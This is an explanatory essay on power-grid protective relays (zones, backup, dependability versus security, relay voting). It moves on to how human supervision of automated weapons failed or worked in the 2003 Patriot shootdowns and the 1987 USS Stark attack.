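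The delays are needed because a relay cannot reliably determine from its own measurements whether a fault near the far end of its line is on that line or the next one. Suppose a relay at substation A protects the 100-kilometer line to substation B. Faults 99 and 101 kilometers away produce almost the same reading at A, although the first is on A's line and the second is on the next. The relay at the start of the next line can easily separate them because it also measures direction, and one fault is in front of it while the other is behind. So the relay at A waits. If the fault is on the next line, the relay at B should clear it within about 5 cycles. If the fault is still there when the delay ends, either it is on A's line or something at B has failed, and the relay at A should open its breaker in both cases. This arrangement, called time grading, lets relays tens of kilometers apart act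 in the right order without exchanging messages.

The drawback of timed zones is that relays are slow to clear faults near the ends of every line. Utilities avoid this delay on their most important lines by connecting the relays at the two ends through optical fiber, radio or a signal on the line itself, so both ends can trip at zone 1 speed wherever the fault is. The timed zones can then serve as backup if the communication fails.

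### One fault and three relays

Suppose three 100-kilometer lines run end to end, from A to B, B to C, and C to D. A power station and the rest of the grid are at A, towns are at B and C, and a city is at D. All the fault current comes from A. A relay at the start of each line faces D, with zone 1 set to 32 ohms, zone 2 to 50 ohms and zone 3 to 88 ohms. A tree falls on the last line, 10 kilometers beyond C.

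| Relay at | Distance to fault | Reading | Zone | Fault would end after | Who then loses supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 km | 4 Ω | 1 | 5 cycles (0.08 s) | D |
| B | 110 km | 44 Ω | 2 | 25 cycles (0.42 s) | C and D |
| A | 210 km | 84 Ω | 3 | 90 cycles (1.5 s) | B, C and D |

All three relays detect the fault almost at once. The relay at C immediately signals its breaker to open, while the relays at B and A start their timers. After 5 cycles, the breaker at C has interrupted the current. The readings at B and A rise out of their zones, the timers reset, and neither relay trips. The city loses its supply, which was unavoidable because a tree was on its only line.

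If the breaker at C jams, the current keeps flowing even though the relay there has correctly signaled it to open. The timer at B runs out, and B's breaker stops the current after 25 cycles. The town at C loses power along with the city, although nothing is wrong with the line between B and C. If the breaker at B jams as well, the relay at A disconnects all three lines after a second and a half.

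Neither backup relay has to identify what failed. Whether the cause is a jammed breaker, a dead relay or a cut wire at C, the relay at B still detects the fault when its delay ends. This makes the scheme robust against failures its designers didn't think of, but it also means the relay at B can't adjust its response to the failure.

### What a relay may do by itself

The relay at B has very little authority. It uses only the voltage and current at its own end of the line, and its zones set how low the reading must be, and for how long, before it acts. It can then open its own breaker, but it can't start a generator, reduce demand in the city or choose a different line to disconnect.

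Some lines also have automatic reclosing, which closes the breaker again after a short pause. According to McDermott and colleagues, up to 90 percent of faults are temporary, such as those caused by lightning or a branch brushing the wire, and disappear once the power is cut. Van Cutsem puts the necessary pause at about half a second, the time air needs to recover its insulating properties. If the fault returns, the relay trips the breaker again. After a set number of attempts, the breaker stays open until someone has dealt with the fault.

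Even the slower zones disconnect a line too quickly for a human to veto it. Zone 3 waits a second or more, which is enough time to notice an alarm but hardly enough to work out which breaker has failed at which substation. An operator would also rarely have a reason to object, since a real short circuit always has to be disconnected.

These limits constrain the relay's action but not its consequences. Opening a breaker is the same action whether the line is nearly idle or carries the last supply into a city, and the relay has no measurement to distinguish the two. Whoever chooses the settings has to consider the difference.

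### Who calculates the settings

Protection engineers at the company that owns the line calculate the reach and delay of each zone using a short-circuit model, a computer model of the network that gives the current for a fault at any point. Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024), a presentation by the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, outlines how they check the results. The engineers pair each relay with the one that backs it up, then simulate faults under different network configurations. In each case, the nearer relay should act first, and its breaker should have time to open before the backup relay acts.

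Neighboring lines often belong to different companies, so one company's mistake can trip another's relay. *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sets mandatory rules for coordinating relays in North America. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved it in *Order No. 847* (2018). A relay owner who develops new settings must update the model data, have the settings reviewed and send them to the owners of connected equipment. Those owners must report any conflicts they find or confirm that they found none, and the first owner must address the conflicts before using the settings. The standard doesn't prescribe a single method, because networks and company practices differ. Its explanatory notes allow neighbors to leave a known conflict in place if their engineers judge it acceptable.

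Like doctrine statements, settings can become wrong without anyone changing them. A new power station changes how much current flows into a fault, and therefore what the relays measure. NERC lets owners either repeat the whole study at least every six years, or compare fault currents with an earlier baseline at least that often and repeat the study where the current has changed by 15 percent or more. Either way, a setting could be wrong for several years before the next required check. Some relays hold several groups of settings and switch between them by season or during thunderstorms, which helps with changes that engineers expect.

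The review matters because a second relay offers no protection against an error that both share. Schweitzer and colleagues write that mistakes in settings and design most often cause two redundant relays to fail together. They recommend careful review over buying the second relay from another manufacturer. They work for a relay manufacturer, but their reasoning holds because an engineer can easily enter the same wrong setting in relays from two manufacturers.

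### Remote or local backup

GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying* calls trying to prevent every failure futile, or at least uneconomic, so engineers also have to limit the damage when one occurs. In the example, the relays at B and A provide remote backup because they are in different substations from the breaker that failed. The alternative is local backup at C, where a breaker-failure relay starts a timer when the breaker is ordered to open. If current is still flowing when the timer ends, the relay opens the neighboring breakers in the same substation.

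*Application Considerations for Local and Remote Breaker Failure Protection* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) compares how two Minnesota utilities choose between local and remote backup. Both use local backup. Xcel Energy sets the timer to twice the breaker's opening time plus one cycle, which is 7 cycles for a breaker that opens in 3. If the first relay takes 2 cycles, an auxiliary relay takes 1 and the neighboring breakers take 3, the fault in the example would end after about 13 cycles, compared with 25 if B had to clear it. The generator in the earlier calculation has a limit of 15.6 cycles, so it would stay in step at 13 cycles but fall out of step at 25.

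In many large substations, each line connects through two breakers. If one jams, opening the breakers next to it still leaves the fault connected through another line, so the substation has to signal the breaker at the far end of that line to open. This is fast, but it needs a communication channel, which older and lower-voltage lines often lack.

The best argument for remote backup is that it doesn't depend on equipment in the failed substation. A substation's relays and breakers typically run on a battery. If the battery fails completely, the main relays, the breaker-failure relay and the breakers can all stop working at once, and only another substation can disconnect the fault. Xcel therefore keeps remote backup even where it has local backup and communications. Great River Energy uses it only where a communications channel is missing or a line has three ends. It accepts the risk because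 battery failures are rare, while human errors in complicated settings are far more common.

Remote backup is complicated mainly because other sources of current distort the distance estimate. Suppose a second power station at B feeds as much current into the tree fault as arrives from A. The doubled current beyond B doubles the voltage drop there, but the relay at A still measures only the current from A. Its reading rises from 84 ohms to 128 (40 for the first line plus twice 44), which is outside its 88-ohm zone, so A would no longer back up B and C. Engineers could extend zone 3 beyond 128 ohms, but whenever the second station was off, the zone would reach 320 kilometers into the grid and overlap with those of relays on many other lines. It would also need a longer delay to let those relays act first. A long reach also makes heavy load more likely to look like a distant fault, which contributed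 to several large blackouts.

Great River usually keeps the remote relay's reach short and relies on local backup to disconnect the other sources first. The relay's reading then falls to its true value, and the relay can trip. In an example from Mulawarman and colleagues, a long-reach zone would take 124 cycles to clear a fault behind a jammed breaker. A shorter zone that starts its 30-cycle delay only after the other sources are disconnected would take about 61. Great River reduces this to 34 by starting the timer when the long-reach zone detects the fault, but the short zone must still confirm the fault before the relay trips.

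Where a utility has communications, Great River's choice seems better for a jammed breaker, because local backup is faster and the remote zone adds a permanent risk of tripping a healthy line. Xcel's choice is easier to defend for the loss of a whole substation, although neither utility explicitly designs for that case. Solar and wind farms further weaken the case for remote backup. Most connect through power electronics that limit the fault current. If a relay has only such sources behind it, the impedance it measures can swing back and forth until it stops detecting the fault. Mulawarman and colleagues prefer sending a signal to the far breaker on these lines.

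Even local backup is too slow for some generators. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a power station with a critical clearing time of 4 cycles, where a single jammed breaker would make the system unstable before any backup could clear the fault. A second breaker in series with the first solves this problem, because either one can interrupt the current.

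## Failing to act and acting wrongly

A second breaker in series makes it more likely that a fault will be cleared, but it also gives the line two breakers that can open by mistake. Relay engineers distinguish dependability, the likelihood that a device acts when it should, from security, the likelihood that it doesn't act when it shouldn't. A relay needs both to be useful, since it could be perfectly dependable by tripping at every flicker or perfectly secure by being switched off.

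### Why one usually costs the other

Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, describe a cycle that utilities go through. A relay fails to trip for a real fault, so the engineers make it more sensitive. Several years may pass without trouble before the relay disconnects a healthy line. The engineers then tend to undo the change, which leaves the line exposed to the next fault that the relay can't detect.

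The cycle occurs because some real faults draw very little current, and a relay sensitive enough to detect them also responds to small imbalances from switching operations or an inaccurate current sensor. At 230 kilovolts and above, one very sensitive setting can respond to faults 1,000 miles away. Pond and colleagues think modern relays can improve dependability and security together, but several of their remedies still involve tradeoffs. For instance, they suggest delaying only the most sensitive setting by 5 to 7 AC cycles, which prevents many false trips but makes the relay take longer to clear the faintest faults.

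The same choice arises when relays at the two ends of a line exchange signals. In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault near the far end trips at once only if the other relay sends permission. In a blocking scheme, it trips unless the other relay sends a signal to hold. If the channel fails, the permissive relay waits and the blocking relay trips. Similarly, when the operator does nothing, a semi-automatic weapon holds fire and an automatic one shoots. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that a blocking scheme would fail to clear 2,122 of every million faults within six cycles, compared with 2,562 for a permissive scheme. But they estimate that the blocking scheme would disconnect a healthy line about once every 21 years, compared with once every 43 years for the permissive scheme.

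In practice, false trips are more common than failures to trip. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a study of one utility that found 79 misoperations among more than 1,400 relay operations in 18 months, with about five false trips for every failure to trip. This is surprising at first, because manufacturers design relays so that a broken one normally doesn't trip. False trips are probably more common partly because a relay has to trip only for the occasional fault on its own line, but has to avoid tripping during every fault on the lines around it.

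### Letting relays vote

Engineers can also change the balance between missed faults and false trips by combining several relays. Suppose each relay misses a real fault with probability m, and trips falsely with probability f when a disturbance elsewhere could trigger it.

If either of two relays can trip the breaker, the pair misses a fault only when both relays miss it, which has probability m². But a false trip by either relay opens the breaker. Both relays correctly hold with probability (1 − f)², so the probability of a false trip is 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f². If both relays must agree to trip the breaker, the probability is 2m − m² for a missed fault and f² for a false trip. With three relays and a majority vote, at least two must make the same mistake, which has probability 3m²(1 − m) + m³ for a missed fault and 3f²(1 − f) + f³ for a false trip.

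| Rule | Missed fault | False trip | Missed fault if m = 0.01 | False trip if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | m | f | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two may trip | m² | 2f − f² | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both must agree | 2m − m² | f² | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three must agree | 3m² − 2m³ | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Compared with a single relay, two relays can make one error a hundred times rarer, but they make the other almost twice as common. A voting scheme with three relays makes both errors about 33 times rarer. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that the voting scheme costs about $50,000 and two relays about $37,000, if the substation already has the batteries, sensors and communication channels. Buying separate sets of those for each relay would cost far more.

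### When relays fail together

These results come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the relays fail independently. A common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, breaks that assumption.

Suppose that one miss in ten has a common cause, such as an error that an engineer copied into every relay. With m = 0.01, all the relays then miss the same fault with probability 0.001. The independent failures of two relays add only 0.009², or about 0.0001, so the total is roughly 0.0011, eleven times what the table gives. Adding ten more relays with the same error wouldn't bring the total below 0.001.

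Schweitzer and colleagues made a more realistic estimate with fault trees, diagrams that combine the failure rates of individual components into a failure rate for the whole scheme. They included the breakers, batteries, sensors and wiring at both ends of a line.

| Scheme | Faults not cleared within six cycles, per million | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 2,562 | 43 years |
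| Two, either may trip | 168 | 37 years |
| Two of three | 160 | 1,090 years |
| Two, with common-cause failures | 1,178 | 36 years |
| Two of three, with common-cause failures | 1,170 | 510 years |
| Two of three, with two schemes sharing a battery, channel and sensors | 1,464 | 98 years |

A second scheme makes missed faults 15 times rarer if common-cause failures are ignored, but only about twice as rare if they are included. Most of the difference comes from an assumption that shared errors in settings or design would defeat the protection at each end in 500 of every million faults, which is an estimate rather than a measured rate. With thorough testing and review of the settings, the figure of 1,178 falls to 268.

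Voting is still worthwhile against false trips, which remain 14 times rarer than with two relays even when common causes are included. It hardly improves dependability, because a jammed breaker won't open no matter how many relays signal it.

Engineers often combine different kinds of relay to avoid shared failures. But if three relays vote on whether to trip and only one is sensitive enough to detect a faint fault, the other two outvote it and the fault continues. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore recommend that relays in a vote be equally sensitive to such faults, which limits how different they can be.

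### How likely a threat has to be

Which error is worse depends on what each one costs. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, W the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of failing to act against a real threat. Holding back has an expected cost of pM, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Acting is better when

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose a captain has to decide whether to fire on a track that is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors or a friendly jet with a crew of two. Counting only deaths, the captain should fire if the probability that the track is a missile exceeds 2/42, or about 5 percent, even if it is probably friendly. If the alternative is an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold rises to 200/240, or about 83 percent.

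The rule assumes the action works. If the interceptor stops only half of missiles, firing saves 20 lives on average instead of 40, and the threshold for the jet rises from 5 to 9 percent. The rule also assumes the captain has to decide now. With a minute to spare, it may be better to call the pilot, since calling would do almost no harm and an answer could move p close to zero.

A relay that disconnects a healthy line usually does little harm if neighboring lines can carry its load, while a fault that continues can wreck equipment or push generators out of step. The threshold for disconnecting a line is therefore low, which explains why utilities have traditionally favored dependability and accepted some unnecessary trips.

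### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The probability p depends on how common real threats are as well as on how good the sensors are. Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war shows how much this matters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that during the 30 days of major combat, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Patriot also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three aviators.

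Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that time, more than 4,000 for each missile. Two of the 11 engagements were wrongly directed at friendly aircraft, which is an error rate of about 0.005 percent per flight but 18 percent per engagement.

Both figures are correct. The first is the risk to a pilot on one flight, and the second is the chance that a target is friendly once Patriot has engaged it. The second could be high even though the first was tiny, because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. A system that recognized every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would have produced 50 alarms, 41 of them false. To keep friendly aircraft to 1 percent of its engagements, Patriot could have made this mistake on no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000.

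The number of sorties only roughly measures how many chances Patriot had to make a mistake, because many flights never came near a battery, while several batteries could track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board thought 60 batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in total. That would put the error rate per observation far below 0.005 percent, but it doesn't change the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft.

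The 18 percent figure does not by itself show that Patriot was too ready to fire. On average, an engaged target was a real missile 82 percent of the time, well above the 5 percent threshold in the captain's example. But the rule applies to each track separately. A system can be almost certainly right about nine tracks and badly wrong about two, and the average would not show this. The average matters less than whether the crews could have checked those two tracks without letting a missile through.

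The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to this war. It was designed for heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of all engagements, and a crew that stopped to check each track might have let some missiles through. With nine missiles in 30 days, operators had more reason and more time to question the computer's output. The board recommended giving them more control.

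### USS Stark, 1987

The crew of the frigate USS Stark made the opposite mistake. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf. The crew never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

The official inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with many passages blacked out, found that the Phalanx gun was in stand-by throughout the attack. This contradicts the captain's account that the crew was still switching it to automatic. The inquiry also found that nobody had put the gun even in its manual anti-aircraft mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* cites unnamed sources who said that the gun's radar should still have sounded an alarm in that mode.

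The gun's operator wasn't there to change the setting. He had gone to the toilet about 19 minutes before the first missile hit, with a senior technician's permission but without telling the tactical action officer. The inquiry gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The gun's operator leaves the combat information center |
| 20:58 | Stark's radar first detects the jet |
| 21:03 | A sailor asks to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer answers "No, wait" |
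| 21:05 | The jet turns toward Stark, and nobody in the center notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile, and the officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The jet fires again, and Stark sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The captain didn't use automatic mode because the gun might have fired at friendly aircraft flying low, and there were many in the Gulf. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that using automatic mode would have been a dereliction of duty under the rules then in force. Industry sources objected that the crew could have set the gun to accept only objects moving at the speed of a missile. That would have excluded helicopters and slow aircraft, but a fighter can match an Exocet's speed of about 600 miles per hour. The captain's concern was therefore reasonable and justifies manual mode, but it doesn't explain why the gun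 was in stand-by with no operator.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. The missiles came from 30 degrees left of the bow, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* places near the edge of the area the gun could cover. The crew had 11 minutes to turn the ship after detecting the jet, but held course. The gun had also been failing one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire. The crew hadn't fired it since 22 March and was overdue for a calibration firing, partly because sailors wrongly believed they could do this only in an approved gunnery area.

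The low base rate helps explain why the officers were calm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. An officer who relied on that record would have put the chance of this jet attacking Stark at well under 1 percent. That was too low to justify shooting the jet down on sight, and a mistake would have killed a pilot from a country that Washington regarded as nearly an ally.

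But the threshold is different for each action. A radio warning has almost no downside if the jet turns out to be harmless, so it is worth sending even when an attack is very unlikely. The same is true of calling the gun's operator back or turning the ship. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi jet came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, the crew asked the pilot to identify the aircraft, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. None of this harmed the pilot, who flew on without turning toward the ship. Stark's officers treated a small chance of attack as a reason to put off the low-risk precautions along with the drastic one.

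The intelligence they received should also have made them less confident in the record. The naval command in the Gulf had warned ships about the risk of an indiscriminate attack, and the day before, the captain had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi flights. The rules of engagement stated that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

One of Stark's warning systems also shows how a very sensitive alarm can give so many false warnings that people stop listening to it. The ship had a receiver that could detect the radar of an incoming missile and sound an alarm. Its operator had turned off the sound because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. He saw no missile warning on his screen, so the alarm might not have sounded for the Exocets even if he had left it on.

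The Navy reprimanded the captain and the tactical action officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The first hit came 11 minutes after the first radar contact and about two minutes after the first launch, so time pressure can't explain their failure. The gun could have reacted within seconds, but someone had to switch it on first.

### Requiring more agreement when the grid is stressed

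A relay's fixed setting is a compromise between days when a false trip is harmless and days when it could start a blackout, so some engineers want to adjust the setting as conditions change. *The Advancement of Adaptive Relaying in Power Systems Protection* presents this as a way for modern relays to combine the benefits of dependable and secure protection.

*Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, tests one version. Measuring devices at a few points on the grid send current readings to a central computer. The computer runs them through a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, and labels the grid "Safe" or "Stressed". The relays operate normally when the grid is safe, but must vote before tripping when it is stressed.

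Suppose three relays protect a line and any one of them can trip it. With the same error rates of 0.01, all three would miss about one fault in a million, but at least one would trip falsely about 3 percent of the time. If two of the three must agree, both rates become about 0.03 percent. Voting therefore makes false trips about 100 times rarer and missed faults about 300 times more common, though missed faults remain rare.

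Whether this exchange makes sense depends on the threshold for acting. On a lightly loaded grid, the harm from a false trip, W, is small because other lines can take over the load. On a stressed grid, those lines may overload and disconnect too, so W rises sharply and the relays should need stronger evidence. But M also rises, because generators running close to their limits fall out of step sooner if a fault continues. Voting makes sense only if W rises faster than M, or if the vote leaves so few missed faults that the greater harm from each one hardly matters. The figures above support the second condition, provided that the relays don't share a defect.

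Voting adds very little delay. NASPI (2012), a presentation published by the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative, reports tests in which a separate controller counted the votes. With voting, the controller's delay averaged about 2 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 without it, and never exceeded 3.18 milliseconds, about a fifth of a cycle on a 60-hertz grid.

Pond and colleagues suggest a related approach for relays that exchange signals. A utility could use the permissive scheme where a false trip would do more harm than a missed fault, and the blocking scheme where the reverse is true. Relays on a line with a branch could also switch schemes automatically, using blocking while the branch is connected and permissive when it isn't.

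Each of these proposals adds another decision that can be wrong. If the central computer mistakes a stressed grid for a safe one, the relays operate as they would have without the scheme. The line loses some dependability for no benefit if the computer makes the opposite mistake. A fault in the equipment that counts the votes is a more serious concern, because when every trip signal passes through one controller, its failure could stop all three relays from opening the breaker. The NASPI presentation also describes an arrangement in which one of the relays counts the votes instead of a separate controller. This adds no delay, but engineers have to reconfigure the relays, and the relay that counts the votes becomes the shared component in place of the controller.

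## What a human veto achieved in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of an American F/A-18. Soldiers were at the controls both times, and the U.S. Army relied on them to catch the computer's mistakes. A British board of inquiry, several American investigations and Army psychologists examined why the soldiers didn't catch these two.

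### A mode from another system

Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system. Once an officer gave permission to begin, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle, leaving its operators little to do. Hawley writes that Patriot got this logic because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War attacks.

Patriot's operators had few ways to influence an engagement short of leaving automatic mode, whereas the captain of an Aegis ship can limit automatic fire by speed, height, bearing and range. Patriot's rules were also "brittle", meaning that they handled clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. Hawley's early studies of the system supported the original guidance not to use automatic mode against aircraft.

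Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 changed the Army's attitude, but its actual record was much weaker. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported two to four interceptions out of 44. The Army rejected this at the time. One failure, at Dhahran, came from a clock error in the software. Soldiers also told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode, although it didn't shoot any down in that war.

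Later tests gave clearer warnings. According to CBS News, a 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing one's own side) in the early 1990s. Patriot crews with simulated missiles had similar problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one case would have shot down four F-16s flying together. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that this information didn't reach training or procedures. Crews kept believing that the computer wouldn't misclassify an aircraft as a missile. Meanwhile the Army cut their training and staffed Patriot with less experienced people.

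### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the jet had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge, received no answer and launched an interceptor.

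The computer had classified the jet by its flight path and its failure to answer IFF. The flight criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought this might explain why the second code was missing. The limited communications also left the crew without a wider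 picture of nearby aircraft.

McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed. The crew's check added almost nothing to the computer's judgment because the transponder's silence had helped produce the wrong classification, and the same silence seemed to confirm it when the crew sent a challenge.

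Better information was available elsewhere. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew that knew this and the two jets' planned route would have been more likely to override the computer.

The British Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because its board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The two figures may also be counted from different moments. The difference matters because the board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

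Waiting would have been hard, though, because the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and hadn't focused on recognizing false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

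The Ministry of Defence doesn't say which mode the battery was in, but it says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. If so, this was closer to an approval than to a failed veto, and requiring a person's approval for every shot wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the crew would have approved this one.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot batteries and friendly pilots were a danger to each other. According to the blog Trench Art, an F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery's radar that was tracking the jet. The missile wrecked the antenna but hurt nobody.

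As a precaution, some Patriot units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, together with another F/A-18. Hawley's account and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarizes Central Command's findings, give this sequence:

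1. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the battalion's command center.
2. The command center also marked the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position.
4. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

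According to Hawley, the tactical director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The Washington Post instead reports that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battery that fired, supports Hawley's account of the order. Riggs cites unnamed sources who said that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers up, which started an automatic launch. Only Hawley says what the officer meant, but the order led to a launch either way.

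Investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. The crew had little time to abort. In Riggs's account, their screens showed the supposed missile destroyed a few seconds after launch.

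It isn't certain what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had taken the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a track where there was no object. In that account, the interceptor flew toward the empty spot, switched on its seeker, found no missile and locked on to White's jet, which happened to be nearby. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs, so investigators couldn't replay the engagement.

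### Why the extra check failed

The standby precaution failed because of how the launcher's state and the battery's mode combine:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing fires | The system fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic mode | Nothing fires | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, the system can't fire in either automatic or semi-automatic mode, so a director can forget which mode is active without anything going wrong. In semi-automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers would have done what the tactical director apparently wanted, and an operator would still have had to approve the shot. But the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers removed the last barrier to firing.

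Keeping the launchers on standby gave commanders time before a launch, but it was a poor way to get a second look at a target. Standby blocks every shot, and an officer can lift it without looking at a particular track or judging whether it is a missile. The officer only has to want the launchers ready, which is sensible when a missile seems to be coming. The check was therefore likely to be lifted in the situation it was meant for.

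The Army later moved the check to the engagement itself. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to engaging a track, so a crew can ready its launchers without authorizing a shot. This would have prevented the misunderstanding on 2 April, but it might not have saved White, because everyone involved believed the track was a missile.

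They believed it partly because two batteries had reported it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post, these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The reports may have shared a cause, which would make them much weaker evidence than two independent reports. Ted Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets. If so, the second report added little, just as a second relay adds little protection when an engineer has entered the same wrong setting in both.

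### Crews that held fire

Other Patriot crews saw similar false tracks and didn't fire. Riggs describes three cases, all involving the battalion that shot down White.

The first happened in Kuwait before the invasion, while Riggs was present. Soldiers were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

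The second case involved the other jet in White's pair. A battery about 100 miles farther south also saw the jet appear on its screen as a ballistic missile, and was ordered to launch. Its officers had more time because they were farther away. They held fire while they examined the flight data, and didn't shoot. Patriot's operators could call up a display showing whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The battery that killed White had the same display, but its interceptors launched before anyone had checked it.

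The third case came a day later, when the computer at the battery that had shot down White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the computer and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Riggs saw only the first case in person, and the other two rest on unnamed sources. If the accounts are accurate, people prevented several more deaths. Each time, they had something that the crew that shot down the Tornado and the tactical director lacked: someone from outside who knew better, time to look at the speed, or a recent reason to distrust the screen. The third case is the least reassuring, because a crew that ignores every alarm will spare friendly aircraft but also let real missiles through.

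Warnings about the false tracks could have given more crews that reason for doubt. A Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered them before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing the information could have minimized the problem.

### Hawley's argument about supervision

Hawley, who investigated the 2003 shootdowns for the Army, thinks people are bad at supervising automation, but the usual response to such accidents is to train operators to supervise it more carefully.

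He first argues that automation changes the operator's job. An operator who works through each engagement by hand has to keep track of what is in the sky. Once the computer takes over those steps, the operator mostly watches and is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, including recognizing the rare case in which the computer is wrong.

To do this, the operator needs vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator also needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Someone who has only been watching has to rebuild that understanding after the alarm, when the time to respond is already running out.

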